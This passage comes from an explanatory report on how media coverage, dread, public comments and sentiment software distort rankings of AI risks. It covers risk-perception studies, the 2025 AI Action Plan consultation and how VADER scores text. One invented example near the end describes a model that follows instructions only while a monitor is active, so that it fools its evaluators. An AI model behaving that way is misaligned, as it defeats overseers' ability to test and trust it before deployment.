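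Regression cannot explain the secondary bias in the same way. It should shift estimates by equal amounts for causes with equal death tolls, which would leave homicide and accidental falls with similar estimates.

### Which examples people use

Hertwig and colleagues also tested how people decide which of two risks is more common. They compared four explanations:

- **Recall:** people count the cases they remember among their family, friends and acquaintances.
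- **Fluency:** people go by how easily they process the name of the risk. The researchers measured this by how often German newspapers mentioned it and, in a second study, by how quickly each person recognised it.
- **Regressed frequency:** people have a roughly accurate sense of how common each risk is, but their estimates drift towards the average.
- **Category:** people know only the average for a broad class, such as diseases or natural hazards.

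Each explanation gives a numerical prediction. For example, if a group remembers 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, the recall explanation predicts that 75% of its members (30 ÷ (30 + 10)) will choose heart disease as the more common cause.

The researchers tested these predictions on 736 pairs of risks, drawn from causes of death, types of cancer and infectious diseases. Recall and regressed frequency did about equally well, with typical errors of 19.8 and 20.5 percentage points. The typical error was 26.6 points for fluency and 29.2 for category.

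The two leading explanations, regressed frequency and recall, fail on different pairs of risks. In 199 pairs, most people chose the rarer risk. Regressed frequency cannot predict these errors because it assumes people know which risk is more common. Recall predicted 162 of them, but it also predicted that most people would choose wrongly in 74 pairs that most people got right. The researchers concluded that people probably switch between methods, for instance when they cannot remember a case among people they know.

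These tests support a narrower version of the availability heuristic. People seem to judge frequency from remembered cases, but mostly from cases in their own lives. Those cases correlated with actual frequency more strongly than newspaper mentions did for infectious diseases (rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.23) and cancers (0.61 and 0.44), but the two correlations were almost equal for causes of death.

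The claim that people overestimate vivid causes of death has held up less well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 answers alongside later data from Germany and Switzerland, and had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes more prominently than their death tolls warranted. People's estimates showed this distortion only in the 1978 data, which were about eight times as probable if drama affected estimates as if it did not. The German and Swiss data were each nearly five times as probable if drama had no effect.

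Pachur then added eight more sets of estimates without media data. The combined evidence leaned towards no effect but was inconclusive, and the analysis using the drama ratings still found a small effect. Pachur compared rank orders, which hide any error too small to change a cause's rank. Missing such errors is a weakness in a study of memory, but they would not affect a ranking.

If Pachur is right, counting articles could produce a worse ranking than asking people how common each harm is. People seem to discount dramatic coverage when they estimate frequency, whereas an article count includes it in full. Asking people probably works better only for familiar harms, such as scams, that have happened to someone they know. Coverage could still change how much people fear a harm, since fear of a harm can differ from beliefs about how common it is.

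### How coverage can grow without new harm

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a claim about a danger can spread by repetition. Each time people hear the claim, it becomes easier to recall and so more believable, which leads more of them to repeat it. Some people join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, and some privately doubt the claim but go along to keep the approval of those around them. If we measure worry by counting posts or comments, we treat both groups as equally worried.

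*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a broader framework to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern. Scientists, news organisations, cultural groups and friends all pass on information about a risk, and each can strengthen or weaken the message. Society's responses, such as new rules or lawsuits, then have effects of their own, which can include further coverage. The misinformation theme in Shen's newspaper sample, which peaked when governments acted on AI, fits this pattern.

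An experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described in Jagiello and Hills (2018), gives some support to the first part of this process. People passed a message about a controversial subject along a chain, and the risk it described grew in the retelling.

The loop can greatly inflate the number of articles about an accident. Suppose an accident leads to 100 articles, and the concern from every 100 articles prompts 80 more. Those 80 prompt 64, the 64 prompt about 51, and the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500. If a second accident does the same harm but every 100 articles prompt only 20 more, the total approaches 125. These invented figures show how an attention-weighted ranking could put one accident far above another that did just as much harm. In the earlier formula for volume, the two accidents differ only in the number of articles per reported event.

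One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In the late 1970s the dump began to leak. Residents campaigned to leave, the story became national news, and the government moved hundreds of families away. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up toxic sites. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) recounts that officials who monitored the chemicals had found the leaks too small to harm anyone's health, so by its account public concern grew far beyond the hazard.

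LitCharts' *Part 2, Chapter 13*, a study guide to Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes the case as still debated. In its account, Sunstein thinks public pressure gives regulators poor priorities, while Paul Slovic, who worked on both the causes-of-death study and the social amplification framework, is more sympathetic to the ordinary person's view. The health effects are hard to establish because one neighbourhood has too few residents to distinguish a small rise in a rare disease from chance.

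The amount of coverage cannot settle the dispute, because a frightening story about a leaking dump could have spread just as far even if the chemicals were not making people ill. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes benefit society. A sudden rise in coverage is therefore a reason to investigate a danger, but weak evidence of its size.

### Events that have never happened

When an event has no precedent, people have no past cases to remember. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people then judge its likelihood by trying to imagine a story that leads to it. The event seems impossible if they cannot think of a plausible story, and likely if one story is compelling. This was speculation that the experiments did not test.

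Judging a risk by how easily it comes to mind can lead people to underestimate or overestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman cite research by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains seemed to think losses larger than those from recent floods were not worth worrying about. People who reason this way about AI would dismiss any disaster much worse than those they have already seen. Tversky and Kahneman also expected that a film about an accidental nuclear war would make such a war seem more likely to its audience, although a film provides no evidence about the real chance. Fiction about AI takeover could likewise make a takeover seem more likely without providing evidence that it is.

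Some catastrophes are also easier to imagine than others. Tversky and Kahneman thought people favour simple stories in which only a few things change, and that one compelling story makes alternatives harder to see. A machine that turns on its makers is one such simple story. A gradual failure involving many companies, regulators and AI systems is much harder to picture, so it may attract fewer articles even if it is more likely.

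Most people can check news about online scams against what has happened to their friends and relatives, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never occurred. The amount of speculation about such a catastrophe, like the number of articles on Risk C in the invented example, may therefore depend largely on how good a story it makes.

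## How dread changes which dangers people fear most

In the late 1970s, two groups of Americans judged nuclear power to be the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, although they expected it to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. Psychologists traced much of this judgment to dread, the sense that a danger is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or imposed. People tend to write negatively about things they dread, so dread can move a danger up a sentiment-weighted ranking without any increase in expected harm.

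### Rating dangers on nine qualities

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured these feelings with rating scales, an approach that became known as the psychometric method. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters and gave them a list of 30 items, from skiing and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk and others rated its benefit. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so an item that seemed three times as risky got 30. Everyone then said how much safer, if at all, each item needed to be.

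Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can control it, how new it is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, a risk that seems new also tends to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, replaces these overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores called factors. Here two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine ratings. Researchers now usually call them unfamiliarity (how new, delayed and poorly understood a danger seems) and dread.

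The names make the two factors sound more distinct than they were in 1978, when ratings of dread correlated at 0.67 with the first factor and 0.60 with the second. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 and found a much clearer separation, with correlations of −0.20 and 0.90. The table shows some of the 2013 participants' average ratings.

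| Rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 | 56 |
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 2.69 |
| Deaths at once (7 = large numbers) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 | 2.36 |
| Fatality of a mishap (7 = certain) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 | 5.08 |
| Personal control (7 = most control) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 | 5.03 |
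| Imposed or chosen (7 = imposed) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 | 1.66 |
| Understanding by those exposed (7 = none) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 | 1.79 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and participants thought the people exposed understood the two about equally well. But participants dreaded nuclear power far more and rated its risk more than three times as high. They dreaded smoking about as little as X-rays and considered it less risky than nuclear power, even though smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

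### Why nuclear power came first

*Rating the Risks* compares how the League members, a group of students, a business club and 15 professional risk assessors ranked the same 30 items. The League members and students put nuclear power first, the business club put it eighth and the experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd. More than 30 years later, Slovic (2012) wrote in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts were still less worried than the public about nuclear power and more worried about X-rays.

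The experts' ratings followed the best estimates of annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and deaths as the same thing. The other groups' ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. Four factors together predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly: dread, the likelihood of a fatal mishap, and the deaths these people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

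Respondents' expectations of a disastrous year explain much of the difference over nuclear power. Almost 40% expected such a year to bring more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths. It put the chance of such an accident at about 1 in 2,000,000 a year, assuming 100 working reactors.

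On those figures, the expected harm from the worst accident is 3,300 ÷ 2,000,000, or less than 0.002 deaths a year. This leaves out lesser accidents and later deaths from cancer. An equally unlikely accident that killed 100,000 people would still have an expected harm of only 0.05 deaths a year. Such an accident would have to happen every two years to match the 50,000 Americans who then died on the roads each year. A very bad outcome can therefore dominate people's fears while adding little to expected harm, provided the estimated probability is roughly right.

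That proviso was seriously disputed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that an official review found the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty. The physicist John Holdren argued that a safety analysis of so complex a system was too likely to contain a serious error for its tiny probabilities to mean much. If the analysts had missed a way for reactors to fail, the public's rating could have been closer to the truth than the experts'. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the disagreement did not show which side was right.

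Agreement with annual deaths is also a narrow test of expertise, because a ranking based only on past deaths would put a catastrophe that had never happened at the bottom, however likely it was. The experts' ratings are therefore a better guide to the risks of cars and surgery, which have long records, than to those of new technologies.

### Fear and the wish for regulation

*Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's review of this research, identifies dread as a more important factor for public policy than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a danger, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

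This pattern partly held in 2013. People ranked the 30 items by risk in much the same order as in 1978 (rank correlation of 0.83), and items that scored higher on dread still seemed riskier. But items that scored higher on unfamiliarity seemed less risky, because the top of the list included well-known dangers such as handguns and smoking. People therefore do not necessarily fear new dangers.

The link between perceived risk and wanting more safety did not replicate. In 1978, perceived risk had correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with how much safer people wanted an item to be. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but on average wanted almost no change in handgun safety. They rated motor vehicles at 50, but the participants who had judged risk wanted vehicles to be nearly eight times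 safer.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people had become more accepting of these risks partly because many of them had fallen. The handgun average may also hide disagreement. If one person wants handguns to be twice as safe and another would accept twice the risk, their answers average to no change. In either case, a measure of how much people fear something can be a poor guide to what they want done about it.

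### How liking a technology makes it seem safer

People may also judge a technology's risks by whether they like it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their good or bad feelings about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychological term for such feelings. Someone who dislikes mobile phones would rate them as more dangerous and less useful than someone who likes them would.

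Perceived risk and perceived benefit should then move in opposite directions. The researchers argue that real risks and benefits tend to rise together, because societies rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. An inverse link in people's answers would therefore come from how they judge the technologies rather than from the technologies' actual risks and benefits.

The first experiment tested whether people rely on this feeling more when they have little time to think. Fifty-four Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. Some could take as long as they liked, while others had 5.2 seconds per item. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The correlation between the risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcohol,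 it fell from 0.07 to −0.71. Correlations calculated separately for each student were also more negative under time pressure, but that difference was only borderline significant.

The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risk would also change their judgment of its benefit, and vice versa. The researchers asked 213 American students to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then gave them short texts describing each technology's risk or benefit as high or low. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. Its readers' average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, as intended, but their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

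The texts shifted the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases, moved the same way in 23%, and did not change in most of the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Describing a risk as high lowered the rated benefit by about one point out of ten, and describing it as low raised the rated benefit by about 0.7. Describing a benefit as high lowered the rated risk by about 0.6. But describing a benefit as low did not raise the rated risk, contrary to the theory.

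The replication confirms that information about risk can change judgments of benefit, and vice versa, but neither team measured whether feelings caused the effect. As Efendic and colleagues point out, people might read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and give consistent answers without feeling much about natural gas.

The inverse link between perceived risks and benefits may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues as an example of the link, but Fischhoff and colleagues reported little systematic relationship, and the 2013 replication found almost none. In both studies, one group judged risks and another judged benefits. The link seems stronger when the same person judges both, which is closer to what people do when they write a post or a product review.

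This matters for AI because people who like a chatbot for saving them time may consider it safer than a less useful one with identical faults. The more useful chatbot would then attract milder criticism per user, even though it would probably cause more harm overall because more people would use it.

### How strong feelings hide odds and numbers

Feelings about a harm do not grow in proportion to its probability, although a harm that becomes ten times as likely should count ten times as much. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

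| Imagined outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

When the shock became 99 times as likely, the students were willing to pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid it. Suppose a second shock were just as harmful but 50% more frightening, and people's payments rose in proportion. They would pay $10.50 to avoid a 1% chance of it, slightly more than they would pay to avoid a 99% chance of the ordinary shock. A ranking based on those payments would put the far less likely harm first.

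The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this pattern probability neglect in a 2002 article of that name. He argued that when a bad outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on the outcome and give little thought to its odds. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median offer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described a gruesome and painful death, the median was $100 for both risks.

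People can also treat a small probability as if it were zero. In an example from Slovic and colleagues, a car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in death, which makes wearing a seat belt seem pointless. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, however, the chance of dying was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. In a small trial, people viewed seat belts more favourably when they considered the lifetime figures, even though both sets of figures described the same risk.

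Feelings also respond little to the number of victims. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people pictured a single oil-soaked bird and answered according to how that image made them feel. Critics objected that the survey described even the largest loss as about 2% of the bird population, so respondents may reasonably have seen all three losses as small.

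The 2013 risk ratings, like tone scores, have too narrow a range to show how much harms vary. Participants could use any number from 10 upwards, but the highest average (77, for handguns) was only 4.5 times the lowest (17, for food colouring and several other items). The actual deaths differ by factors of thousands.

Text about AI has the same limits. A post about a chatbot that encouraged one suicide can be as anguished as a post about a chatbot that encouraged a hundred. A story about human extinction can be just as frightening whether the author puts the chance at 10% or one in a million. The tone of such texts mainly reflects how bad the imagined outcome is.

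### What psychometric surveys show about AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the psychometric method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next decade, on subjects including driving, medicine, art, politics and war. Each person in a representative sample of 1,100 Germans rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (negative to positive). Participants thought many of the developments were likely, but often also risky, of limited use and bad overall.

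The average ratings of risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the differences in overall value between statements. Benefit had more influence than risk, with standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50. Negative sentiment about a use of AI may therefore come as much from believing it is useless as from believing it is dangerous. A program that scores tone would probably treat "this is pointless" and "this could kill someone" as similar evidence of a problem.

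How likely participants thought a development was had no significant relationship with how they valued it overall. People can sensibly consider a war fought by machines terrible whether or not they expect one, so this is not a mistake on their part. But an analyst who ranked AI developments by these value ratings would leave out probability.

Brauner and colleagues did not ask how much people dreaded each development or how familiar it seemed, so their survey cannot show which AI harms would score highest on the two classic factors. Other studies they review give some indirect evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues found that people consider AI built for specific tasks less risky when they are familiar with it and trust it, and more risky when they worry about privacy. In a 2019 British survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found that people felt powerless over AI's development,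 which they thought governments and companies controlled.

Powerlessness is one of the feelings that go with dread, so AI may share part of nuclear power's profile. But that profile would apply to AI as a whole. To rank AI risks, researchers would need separate dread ratings for risks such as deepfakes, biased hiring software and loss of control, and estimates of the harm from each.

### How averages hide disagreement

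The 96.4% figure describes differences between statements, not between people. Each of the 1,100 participants rated 15 statements, so each statement received about 230 ratings. Averaging these ratings cancels out most individual differences, so the pattern is much tidier than any one person's answers would show.

Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between ratings of risk and benefit both for the group's averages and for each student separately. They excluded cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings. Among students without a time limit, the group's averages correlated at −0.62. The correlations for individual students averaged only −0.33 and ranged from −0.73 to 0.30. Some students therefore tended to rate riskier technologies as more beneficial, the opposite of the group's pattern.

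People also disagree about what they dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no agreement about the order of the 30 items) to 1 (identical orders). Agreement was 0.37 for overall risk and 0.28 for dread, which means that the dread rankings of two randomly chosen participants would correlate at only about 0.27. The average ranking is still a fair summary of the group, but it depends heavily on who is in it. A sentiment score for an AI risk is also an average, taken over the people who chose to write about that risk.

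## Who writes public comments on AI and what the counts show

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI policy should be. More than 9,000 individuals replied, and about 95% of them wrote about copyright. Ranking AI risks by how many replies mentioned them would put the copying of artists' work far above every other risk. The copying may do serious harm, but the size of its lead also depends on who chose to reply.

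### How a request for comment works

According to a guide from the MIT Communication Lab, a US agency that invites comments on a draft rule must review them and respond to the issues they raise before finalizing the rule. A request for information is looser because the agency has no draft yet and is asking for facts and ideas. The White House used one to prepare its AI Action Plan, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as advisory and without the force of law.

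Agencies ask for public comments because outsiders know things that officials do not. Brookings's guide to commenting (2018) notes that government specialists may know their subject deeply without knowing how a policy would affect a particular market, activity or person. A nurse who describes how a diagnostic program fails on her ward may give an agency information it lacked. Further copies of a letter the agency has already read add no such information, even when the senders are sincere.

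The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters, the prewritten texts that groups ask their supporters to send. The EPA accepts that public support or opposition may help guide policy, but it bases its decisions on reasoning and evidence.

### The AI Action Plan consultation

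The government's request for information was open from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, hosts the replies. According to its *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the government wanted priority actions that would sustain American dominance in AI and spare private companies needless burdens. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the suggested topics included data centres, chips, open-source development and government procurement. Commenters could write about dangers, but those topics did not prompt them to.

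The government published 10,068 replies, roughly one for every 34,000 Americans. The White House (2025) said their volume reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) called them a representative snapshot of the country's opinions. The respondents were self-selected, so the replies can't be assumed to represent the country, though a random sample of 10,000 people would be more than large enough to do so.

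The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to analyse all the replies. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 9,313 of them, about 93%. Around 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and more than 90% were extremely short, negative in tone and, in IFP's judgment, without substance. Weighting the count by negativity would probably push copyright further ahead of subjects that organisations raised in neutral prose, even if a program scored tone perfectly.

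Carvão and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to filter out replies that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. It removed only 485, including one that simply asked for data centres in Utah, whereas IFP's description covers more than 8,300 replies from the same collection. The counts probably differ because IFP was looking for policy proposals, while Carvão and colleagues kept any substantive opinion on AI policy. Removing "non-substantive" comments before counting could therefore leave copyright far in the lead or eliminate most of its support, depending on the definition.

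### What individuals, companies and academics raised

The ranking of subjects also depends on what an analyst counts. Copyright comes first by number of submissions. IFP also counted recommendations, but only from the 721 submissions it attributed to organisations. It found 4,784 and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. The most common were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations and export controls had 194. The average organisation made between six and seven recommendations, so this method gives more weight to those with the staff to write long submissions.

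Industry associations and the developers of the most advanced models focused on infrastructure and deregulation. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and found that Google and Meta wanted federal law to override differing state laws. Microsoft and IBM emphasized trust and documentation more. IFP found that the leading developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. These companies probably know more than anyone about how their systems fail, so a danger may be large even if their submissions don't mention it.

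Academic institutions wrote mostly about basic science and infrastructure. Their recommendations on basic science included more federal research money and access to computing power, which would benefit universities. Exceptions included a Harvard group that warned AI could manufacture consensus and manipulate voters.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without researchers choosing the categories in advance. They found that individuals were strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with how AI is developed. The finished Action Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns.

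The IAPP reached a similar conclusion by comparing the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan took up their calls for AI education, data centres, energy supply and cooperation between government and business. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. Nearly all the individuals had also raised copyright, so the plan left out the most frequent subject in the consultation.

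That outcome fits the principle that comments are not votes, but it is weak evidence that officials weighed the arguments well, because the administration had announced its aims before anyone commented.

### How often commenters raised loss of control

None of these four analyses gives the number of comments about loss of control or misalignment, though some commenters did raise the subject. Davis (2025), writing as an individual, warned of a serious risk that people would lose control of machines able to do everything humans can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI poses existential risks to humanity. The core themes that Just Security identified in its round-up of organisations' submissions include energy, export controls and copyright, but not loss of control or misalignment.

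The IFP topic closest to loss of control is evidence of risks, with 605 recommendations, or about 13% of the total. These include model testing, incident reporting and research into how models work, which could all serve many purposes besides preventing loss of control. IFP may also have filed some recommendations about loss of control under security or regulation, so the true count could be higher or lower than 605.

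Carvão and colleagues sorted comments into six worldviews, one of which, "Safety Advocate", covers catastrophic risk and alignment. The number of comments with that label is a poor measure of how many discuss misalignment. The model had to give each comment two labels, so a comment could receive this one as its second-best fit. Their examples of safety advocates also include Intel, which wrote about secure hardware and privacy.

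Classification errors matter more when a subject is rare. When the researchers compared Gemini with GPT-4 Turbo, the two models agreed on worldviews about 85% of the time. Suppose 100 of the 9,583 comments they kept were about catastrophic risk, and the model wrongly gave the safety label to 2% of the others. That would produce about 190 false matches, nearly twice the number of real ones.

If 95% of individual commenters wrote about copyright, as IFP reports, only about 470 wrote solely about other subjects. Loss of control could therefore have been the sole subject of at most a few hundred individual comments, although it may also have come up in some comments about copyright.

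### Why some people write and others do not

People who write public comments are self-selected. Writing a comment takes time, so people are more likely to do it if they have a lot at stake or if someone asks them to. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator knows what she has lost and why. Someone who pays slightly more for a loan because of a faulty scoring program may never find out. A future catastrophe has no victims yet to write comments, and some of the people it would harm have not been born.

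People with a shared, concentrated interest are also easier to organise. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports that a group of 400 entertainment celebrities was among those who responded to the White House. Borrowers overcharged by a scoring program have no comparable group, since most of them do not know they have this in common.

Participation varies widely between consultations. When NITRD later asked about the government's plan for AI research, it published 333 responses, about a thirtieth of the earlier total. The drop may be partly due to NITRD's promise to consider the Action Plan comments again. Another White House request asked which AI regulations to cut and drew hundreds of comments from industry and outside groups, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025).

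*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied greatly. In Australia, individuals sent only 36% of the submissions and companies sent 24%. The study links the differences to how each government publicised and designed its consultation, and to local concerns about AI.

These comparisons cannot show why any particular person stayed silent. Some people may have known about a risk and thought it unimportant, which would be relevant to a study of public opinion. A comment count does not distinguish them from people who had never heard of the risk or the consultation.

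### How one campaign can reorder a ranking

In this invented example, a consultation receives 600 comments about biased hiring software, 400 about the copying of artists' work and 300 about loss of control. The editor of an artists' newsletter then suggests a letter and asks the newsletter's 100,000 subscribers to write in. Of the 2,000 (2%) who write, 1,500 send the letter unchanged and 500 reword it.

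| Subject | Before the campaign | After the campaign | With one copy of the identical letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Copying of artists' work | 400 | 2,400 | 901 |
| Loss of control | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The campaign moves copying from second place to first, although the harm from all three risks is unchanged. Removing the identical letters reduces its lead but does not restore the original order, because the 500 reworded letters remain. An equally successful campaign about loss of control would move that risk from last place to first, with 2,300 comments, or 801 after the same correction.

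### Fake and duplicated comments

The newsletter's readers are at least real people who chose to write. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

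A few sources produced most of the fakes. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that a coalition of broadband companies and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments. The contractors, who were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, instead made up comments and signed them with real people's names without permission. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

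According to The Daily Beast, one 19-year-old college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments using automated software and invented identities. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three more companies that had supplied fake comments agreed that year to pay $615,000.

Removing duplicates corrects nearly all of the error from the simplest of these methods, such as one person sending the same text a million times. It works less well against fakes with varied wording, which look like separate comments. Schneier on Security (2021) says the FCC fraud was discovered because it was crude, and warns that AI can produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. If a campaign had a language model reword every letter, deleting identical texts would remove none of them.

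Deleting duplicates can also remove genuine opinions. A thousand people who sign the same form letter may all mean it, and the Center for Progressive Reform has published an argument that agencies should take such mass expressions of preference more seriously. An analyst can count the different arguments by keeping one copy of each letter, or count the people who took part by keeping every copy, provided the signatures are real.

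Checking identities would eliminate false signatures, but filtering can't add the views of people who never commented. NITRD removed duplicate and irrelevant submissions before it published the Action Plan comments, and about 95% of the remaining comments from individuals were still about copyright.

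## How sentiment software scores a text about harm

A sentiment-weighted ranking needs a number for the tone of each text. Software usually supplies it, because there can be tens of thousands of articles, too many for people to read. One popular program, VADER, looks up each word's value in a list, adds up the values and converts the total to a score between −1 (most negative) and +1 (most positive). Researchers at Fordham University ran VADER on 3,494 records of harm or possible harm from AI, and it labelled most of them positive.

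### How VADER works

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built *VADER* for social media posts. They collected more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons and had ten people rate each from −4 to +4. They then dropped entries whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely, which left about 7,500. "Great" scores 3.1, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5. Any word not on the list counts as zero.

VADER then adjusts these values for context. The main rules, from Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, are:

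- **Negation:** a word such as "not" or "without" among the three words before a scored word multiplies its value by −0.74. "Good" is worth 1.9, so "not good" is worth about −1.4.
- **Emphasis:** "extremely" just before a scored word moves its value 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
- **Capitals:** a scored word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
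- **"But":** values before the word "but" count half, and values after it count one and a half times.
- **Exclamation marks:** each one, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total, x, and converts it to the final score:

score = x ÷ √(x² + 15)

The formula keeps every score between −1 and +1 by compressing large totals. A total of −2 gives −0.46, −10 gives −0.93 and −20 gives −0.98, so making the total ten times larger, from −2 to −20, only about doubles the score.

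Hutto and Gilbert count a text as positive if its score is 0.05 or higher and as negative if its score is −0.05 or lower. Word values that add up to 0.2 are enough to make a text positive. "Authority" has a value of 0.3, so a report in which it was the only scored word would count as positive.

### Two worked examples

Kelber's programming tutorial, *Sentiment Analysis*, includes part of the word list. The printed values are enough to score two invented sentences, one about a vivid injury and one about a model that misleads its evaluators.

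| Sentence | Scored words | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot attacked its operator, who was in agony. | attacked (−2.0), agony (−1.8) | −3.8 | −0.70 |
| The model follows its instructions only when the monitor is active. | active (1.7) | 1.7 | +0.40 |

The model in the second sentence obeys while someone is watching and may do anything afterwards. Its evaluators would see it obey and might approve it for use by millions of people. VADER scores the sentence as positive because people generally consider "active" a pleasant word. If the sentence used "running" instead, the score would be zero, although the model would be just as dangerous.

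Some of the values come from internet slang. "Hand" is worth 2.2, apparently because people once used it in chat as shorthand for "have a nice day", so the word makes a report of a crushed hand score much more positively. Some numbers have values too. "It affected 2,000,000 people" scores only −0.15, while "It affected 187 people" scores −0.69 because 187 is slang for murder, and "It affected 143 people" scores +0.56 because 143 is slang for "I love you".

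### What the Fordham study found

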